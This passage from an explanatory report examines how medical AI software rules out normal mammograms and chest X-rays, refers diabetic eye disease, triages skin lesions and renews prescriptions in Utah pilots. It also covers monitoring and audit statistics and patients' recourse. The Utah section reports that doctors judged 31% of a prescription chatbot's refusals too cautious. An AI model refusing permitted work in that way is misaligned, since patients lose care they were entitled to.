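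Hall calls the combination's specificity comparable to that of the other methods, but the combination would wrongly recall 4.2% of healthy women, compared with 2.3% for two radiologists. Nobody in this comparison could dismiss the software's flags. When readers in the London study arbitrated between a radiologist and the software, they removed most of the false alarms but also most of the software's earlier detections. The 60.2% is therefore closer to what a programme could find by acting on every flag than to what it would find after review.

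A weakness of the study is that the two radiologists did not judge each case independently. The second may have known what the first had decided, and the recall figures for double reading came from their joint decisions.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Rule-out is the form of delegation closest to everyday use. Software closes the cases it scores as clearly normal, and clinicians read the rest. Vara (2026), the Berlin company that makes the software used in PRAIM, announced on September 2 that it had received a European certificate for rule-out in breast screening. The software can report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist reading it, but at least one radiologist must read every other mammogram.

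The certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, who are much more likely to have cancer. The software is a class IIb medical device in the EU. Vara already had a certificate for using it as an independent second reader.

The idea goes back to earlier research by Vara's team. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a study by Christian Leibig and colleagues using nearly 1.2 million past mammograms from German screening. Their software classified examinations as normal or highly suspicious when it was confident, and sent the uncertain ones to radiologists. This worked better than either radiologists or software alone, and the team estimated that it could cut the workload by up to 70%. In PRAIM, the software offered its confident classifications as suggestions, which radiologists could reject.

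Vara's main study, PRAIM, therefore tested a different arrangement from the one the company's new certificate allows, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Vara describes PRAIM only as an important part of the evidence for its certificate.

PRAIM provides useful evidence about rule-out because radiologists checked the examinations that the software would have closed without them. The software tagged 262,055 examinations (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of the women in this group and found cancer in 45 of them. That is about 67 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with about six in the study as a whole.

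Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, instead of 17.6%, and there would have been 15.0% fewer recalls. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination and 67 seconds on each of the others, so leaving the tagged ones unread would have saved a little under half the reading time. If radiologists spent that time on difficult cases, they might find more cancers than the programme would miss by skipping the tagged ones.

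A threshold that rules out more mammograms saves more work but misses more cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past three-dimensional mammograms. Rule-out could have cut radiologists' reading by about 70% but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. In PRAIM, the 45 cancers were 1.6% of the total. The programs and images differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

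PRAIM's calculation also assumes that two radiologists read each remaining examination, as they did in the study, whereas Vara's certificate requires only one. If a programme closed the normal examinations unread and also used a single reader for the rest, PRAIM's calculation would cover only the first change.

### Monitoring without reading

Vara has built a monitoring system, ATMON, to keep rule-out safe. It sets the software's threshold at each screening site, tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, and monitors daily performance, including how many women the site recalls and how many cancers it finds. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading all of the site's exams.

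Vara presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. ATMON provides oversight of the results as a whole rather than approval of each one, because nobody can overrule a result without looking at the case. Whether that satisfies the Act may depend on how regulators interpret its requirement that people be able to override the software.

A system like ATMON should be good at catching large, sudden changes. When Google's software flagged far too many women at two London services, the problem was visible in the totals within about two weeks. If a new scanner made Vara's software classify far more women as normal, that change should be just as easy to notice.

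A small rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. A site that screens 20,000 women a year would find about 125 cancers at PRAIM's rate, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 11. If the software began closing cases that contained one in 20 of the cancers radiologists would have found, the site would find about six fewer a year, which nobody could distinguish from chance variation. Combining figures from many sites would help if they all had the same problem.

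Radiologists could read a random sample of the closed examinations, but it would contain very few cancers. At the same site, the software would close about 11,300 examinations a year. Radiologists who read a tenth of them would find a cancer about once every five years. Sampling across a national programme would find cancers much more often, but it might still miss a problem at one site.

Interval cancers provide a better check, but they appear only after months or years. Radiologists can then review the archived images and judge whether the cancer was visible. They can't ask a colleague what they noticed or why they cleared the woman, because no radiologist read the images at the time. The woman can question the programme about its threshold, but no reader can answer for her case.

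Having radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal may be less protective than it sounds. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 7,700 such examinations. In the comparison group, where they couldn't see the tags, they found one for every 4,300. The tag may have led radiologists to look less carefully, but the difference could also be due to chance or to how they chose which examinations to read with the software.

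Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt rule-out immediately, because national guidelines have to allow it first. Germany's double-reading guideline and the American mammography rules would both have to change.

### Normal chest X-rays

Rule-out software for chest X-rays came earlier, as Oxipit's ChestLink received its European certificate in 2022. It reports an X-ray by itself only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to radiologists. According to *Beyond autonomy*, it has a sensitivity of 99.9% and can report 36.4% of normal X-rays.

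The work this saves depends on the share of X-rays that are normal. If 80% of a clinic's X-rays are normal, having the software report 36.4% of those removes 29% of the workload. In a hospital where only 28% are normal, it removes about 10%.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, 72% of which were abnormal. The software correctly left 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays for radiologists, but it could report only 28% of the normal ones itself, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. The original radiology reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays. The software's higher figure doesn't mean it was better at diagnosis, because it also left 72% of the normal X-rays for radiologists, and software that refers most patients can miss very few abnormalities.

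A normal chest X-ray is also harder to define than a normal mammogram. A screening mammogram is mainly a search for one disease, while a chest X-ray can show problems in the lungs, heart, bones and elsewhere. Rule-out software has to exclude all of these with confidence, which helps explain why ChestLink leaves so many normal X-rays to radiologists.

### The flags that remain

Rule-out does not directly stop clinicians from dismissing correct flags. In PRAIM's calculation, almost all of the extra detection remained because radiologists still received alerts on suspicious examinations. Rule-out would not have changed how often they rejected those alerts, which was just over half the time.

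Having software rule out normal examinations might indirectly make radiologists readier to believe its flags. Without thousands of normal examinations to read, they would have more time for each flag and would find cancer more often. But they would also see more false flags in a row as they worked through a long list of suspicious cases, which might make them more sceptical. No trial of rule-out has measured which effect is larger.

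A delegation rule could also send the most suspicious cases straight to further tests. In Sweden's MASAI trial, recalling every woman whose examination the software labelled extra high risk would have found cancer in at least 28% of them, higher than the 15% among women recalled in PRAIM. But researchers can't tell whether the extra recalls would have been worthwhile until they know how many of the women the radiologists cleared had cancer.

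## Software that makes the whole decision

Some software refers patients to a specialist without a clinician reading the images first. American clinics have been able to use such software for diabetic eye disease since 2018. Newer programs discharge people with harmless moles or handle repeat prescriptions, though clinicians still check much of that work.

### An eye test at the diabetes clinic

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but timely treatment prevents most of the vision loss. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye examinations even while they see well. Many skip them, partly because they require an extra appointment with another doctor.

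LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, lets a primary care clinic test for retinopathy. According to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, a trained operator takes two photographs of each eye, and the software returns a result in less than a minute. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient is tested again in 12 months.

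The specialist can still decide that a referred patient is healthy, but only after examining the eye itself.

The FDA authorised the software in 2018 after Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 primary care patients. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives the software's sensitivity as 87.2% and its specificity as 90.7%. Expert graders set the reference standard using wider photographs and scans of the retina's layers, so the trial could count disease that the software's images did not show.

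OSF HealthCare, an American hospital group, says in Digital Diagnostics' *Transforming Global Healthcare With Artificial Intelligence* that nearly a quarter of the patients it tested were positive, or about 240 of every 1,000. If the software is as accurate there as in the trial, about 165 of those 240 have the disease and 75 don't. It also misses 24 patients who have the disease, about one in 31 of those it clears. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so a test the following year will often catch these cases in time, but the same miss rate would be alarming for a fast-growing cancer.

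Two competing programs, EyeArt and Aeye-DS, also have FDA clearance. Headlines on the Digital Diagnostics website show that the hospital groups Banner Health and SSM Health were using autonomous AI eye tests by late 2025.

A positive test helps only if the patient then sees the specialist. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins clinics who had been referred either by a primary care provider or because of the software's result. Screening with the software was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care. Getting a definite result the same day may persuade people to go, but this was not a randomised trial. One of the researchers, Abràmoff, founded the company that developed the software.

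Abràmoff has said that the company accepts responsibility for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), he and two colleagues argue that developers should be liable for harm from autonomous software when clinics use it as intended. This gives an injured patient a company to claim against, but the patient may still have to show that something went wrong beyond the one-in-eight miss rate expected from the trial.

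### Skin cancer checks in the British health service

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses people whose family doctors have referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. Only about 6% of people referred this way turn out to have it, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and technologies.

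A staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels it benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to seek help if the lesion changes. If DERM flags possible cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. The software therefore makes the decision alone only when it labels a lesion benign, and a dermatologist can still dismiss a correct flag.

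DERM has a European certificate in class III, the highest risk class, and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* confirms that the certificate covers use with or without a clinician's second look. NICE's draft guidance had called for more research first, but in May 2025 NICE recommended that the health service could use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

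NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, which fits the figures in NICE's report. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles, and the company assumes in its economic model that DERM clears 42% of the remaining patients who don't have cancer.

In the company's data from live use, DERM detected 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas, the type that causes most skin cancer deaths. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed by a recent version and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. Missed cancers are hard to count because doctors seldom biopsy lesions that look harmless. One study that NICE considered used a single dermatologist's opinion as the reference standard for lesions without a biopsy. If the dermatologist and the software both mistook a cancer for a harmless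 mole, the study would have counted the software as correct.

At two hospital trusts, clinicians who reviewed DERM's discharges overturned 40 to 50% of them. NICE also cites an estimate that a second review raises sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. These figures come from different sources, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. Of 1,000 suitable patients, 60 have cancer, and DERM discharges about 400 people, 3 of whom have it. Reviewers catch about 2 of those 3 and return 160 to 200 people to the urgent pathway, or around 100 for each cancer caught. Skin Analytics charges £17 per review, so the reviews alone cost about £3,800 per cancer caught.

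The NHS is dropping the second look for most patients. NHS England advises hospitals to consider a second look when they first introduce DERM. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, guidance from December 2025 recommends that hospitals move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run the system.

Clinicians will continue to take a second look at cases involving patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. DERM missed no cancers among these patients in the company's recent data, but there were few cases. In the two studies for which NICE gives figures, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. Keeping clinicians involved where the evidence is most limited makes sense, provided these patients don't wait longer as a result.

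### Renewing a prescription

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles renewals for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants and birth control. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription or transfer the patient to one of the company's doctors. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

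Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that seven months after the launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, the software would send renewals directly and doctors would check them afterwards. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 renewals before starting that phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now has to complete 250 within each group of drugs and get the state's approval. The change is sensible because a good record with blood pressure pills is little evidence about how the software will handle antidepressants. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the state has to make a new decision for it to continue beyond that.

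In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. The 97% figure favors the software because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, so second reviews could only raise the approval rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

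Doctors considered 31% of the software's refusals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would save some patients a wait, but could also let through renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to halt the pilot. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or that a drug is causing problems. This is a good objection if the doctor would have looked for these signs, but a doctor who approves dozens of refills between appointments may ask fewer questions than the chatbot does.

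About three months into the pilot, Utah said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Another Utah pilot lets software start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that chooses an acne cream from a list of approved treatments, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues the prescriptions and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. Two further pilots, for refills and pelvic floor exercises, had not begun by early October.

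Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets software prescribe. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

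Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, and each company must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. In the later phases, that doctor may be held responsible for a prescription they never saw. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, unless the doctor has real control over the rules the software follows. Digital Diagnostics' approach, in which the developer is responsible for the software's result, better matches responsibility to control.

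### Limits, refusals and audits

If nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, the software's permitted use has to be narrow enough to test thoroughly. LumineticsCore is only for adults with diabetes who haven't previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Nolla's app excludes children, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

The software also has to refuse cases it can't handle. At Johns Hopkins, patients whose eye images gave no result went to a specialist, just like those who tested positive. Another Utah pilot, from Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs and must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or severe side effects, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Such rules work only if the software has the relevant facts. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, a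 chatbot may miss it, and in May 2026 Utah officials examined whether to require that Doctronic have access to patients' health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

Clinicians can then audit a random sample of the decisions. The difficulty is that serious errors may be rare. Suppose that 1 in every 2,000 patients whom the software clears has a missed cancer. The chance that any one patient in the sample does not have one is 1,999 in 2,000, so the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none is:

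(1,999 ÷ 2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

An audit of 1,000 patients would therefore find no errors about 61% of the time, and it would be little better at detecting that the error rate had doubled.

| Patients in the sample | Chance of finding no missed cancer if the rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 6,000 | 5% | 0.2% |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every missed cancer. An auditor who looks at the same photographs and recognises only half of the missed cancers would find none in 78% of samples of 1,000.

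An audit's chance of catching an error depends more on the number of cases checked than on the percentage. In the last stage of its treatment pilots, Utah requires doctors to check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If the software issues 300, doctors might check only 30, and there is a 74% chance that those 30 would include no examples of an error that affects one prescription in 100. Auditors could find more errors by concentrating on borderline cases, but they would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

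A health service could also match all the patients DERM discharged against a cancer registry and count those who were later diagnosed with cancer at the same site. Like a count of interval cancers, this would include cancers that an auditor couldn't see in the photograph, but the results would come late.

Somebody also has to decide in advance when to stop the software. In Utah's treatment pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly sampling. Doctronic's 91% agreement would miss both thresholds. But agreement is a crude measure, because a doctor's minor quibble counts as much as a dangerous mistake. Even if doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate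 could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 84.

### Asking for a person

Patients in Utah's pilots can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and the treatment pilots must offer a free video or phone consultation with a clinician at any hour. NHS England recommends that hospitals get patients' informed consent before DERM analyses their images. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them.

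This right is most useful to people who already suspect a mistake. Someone whose mole keeps growing after DERM classifies it as benign has a reason to ask for a dermatologist, but someone with an early cancer that looks unchanged probably won't ask. The right is also of little use if asking for a person means waiting months. Patients in interviews that NICE reviewed liked how quickly DERM assessed them, though other evidence suggested that many would also have liked to see a dermatologist face to face. If many patients go back to their family doctors for reassurance, those visits will take up some of the time the service saved.

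As in flag-and-review, the person who takes the second look should judge the case before seeing the software's answer.

### Where no specialist is available

The case for letting software decide is strongest where no specialist is available. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes programs in Tanzania that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in areas with few radiologists. In an early test there, one program had an AUC of 0.84, well below the best current software. But requiring a radiologist to read the X-ray first doesn't help a patient whose X-ray would otherwise go unread. If the software's result is positive, a laboratory test of the patient's sputum can check it.

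Where specialists are available, the main benefit is that no reviewer can dismiss a correct finding. The London readers overruled Google's software on 93 women with cancer. When LumineticsCore correctly detects retinopathy, the patient gets a referral. The drawback is that patients with false positives are referred too, which is acceptable when the referral is for an eye examination but would be much less acceptable for a biopsy.

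A mistake in the software can affect every clinic that uses it. A careless dermatologist endangers their own patients, and colleagues may notice, but a faulty update could cause the software to label the same kind of melanoma benign across the country on the same day. Even software that works as intended makes many mistakes when it assesses enough patients. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) reports that DERM's benign results were right 99.8% of the time. England had more than 650,000 urgent skin referrals in 2023/24. If DERM discharged 30% of them and one discharge in 500 was wrong, about 390 people a year would leave the urgent pathway with cancer.

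Dermatologists make such mistakes too. In the same report, their face-to-face clearances were right 98.9% of the time. At that rate, they would miss more than 2,000 cancers in the same number of discharges. The comparison is rough because the dermatologists may have been clearing harder cases, but 390 errors could still be an improvement.

Brown and Yamoah's other objection is harder to answer with accuracy figures. They write that patients in the Tanzanian programmes don't learn that software read their X-rays, how often it is wrong, or how to ask for a clinician to check. A person with tuberculosis whom the software clears may go home untreated and infect others, without knowing there was a decision to question. Brown and Yamoah want programmes to tell patients this, explain results in plain terms, and let a human override the software. A clinic without a radiologist could do the first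 two immediately, and could send disputed X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere. That would give patients some recourse without making everyone wait for a specialist.
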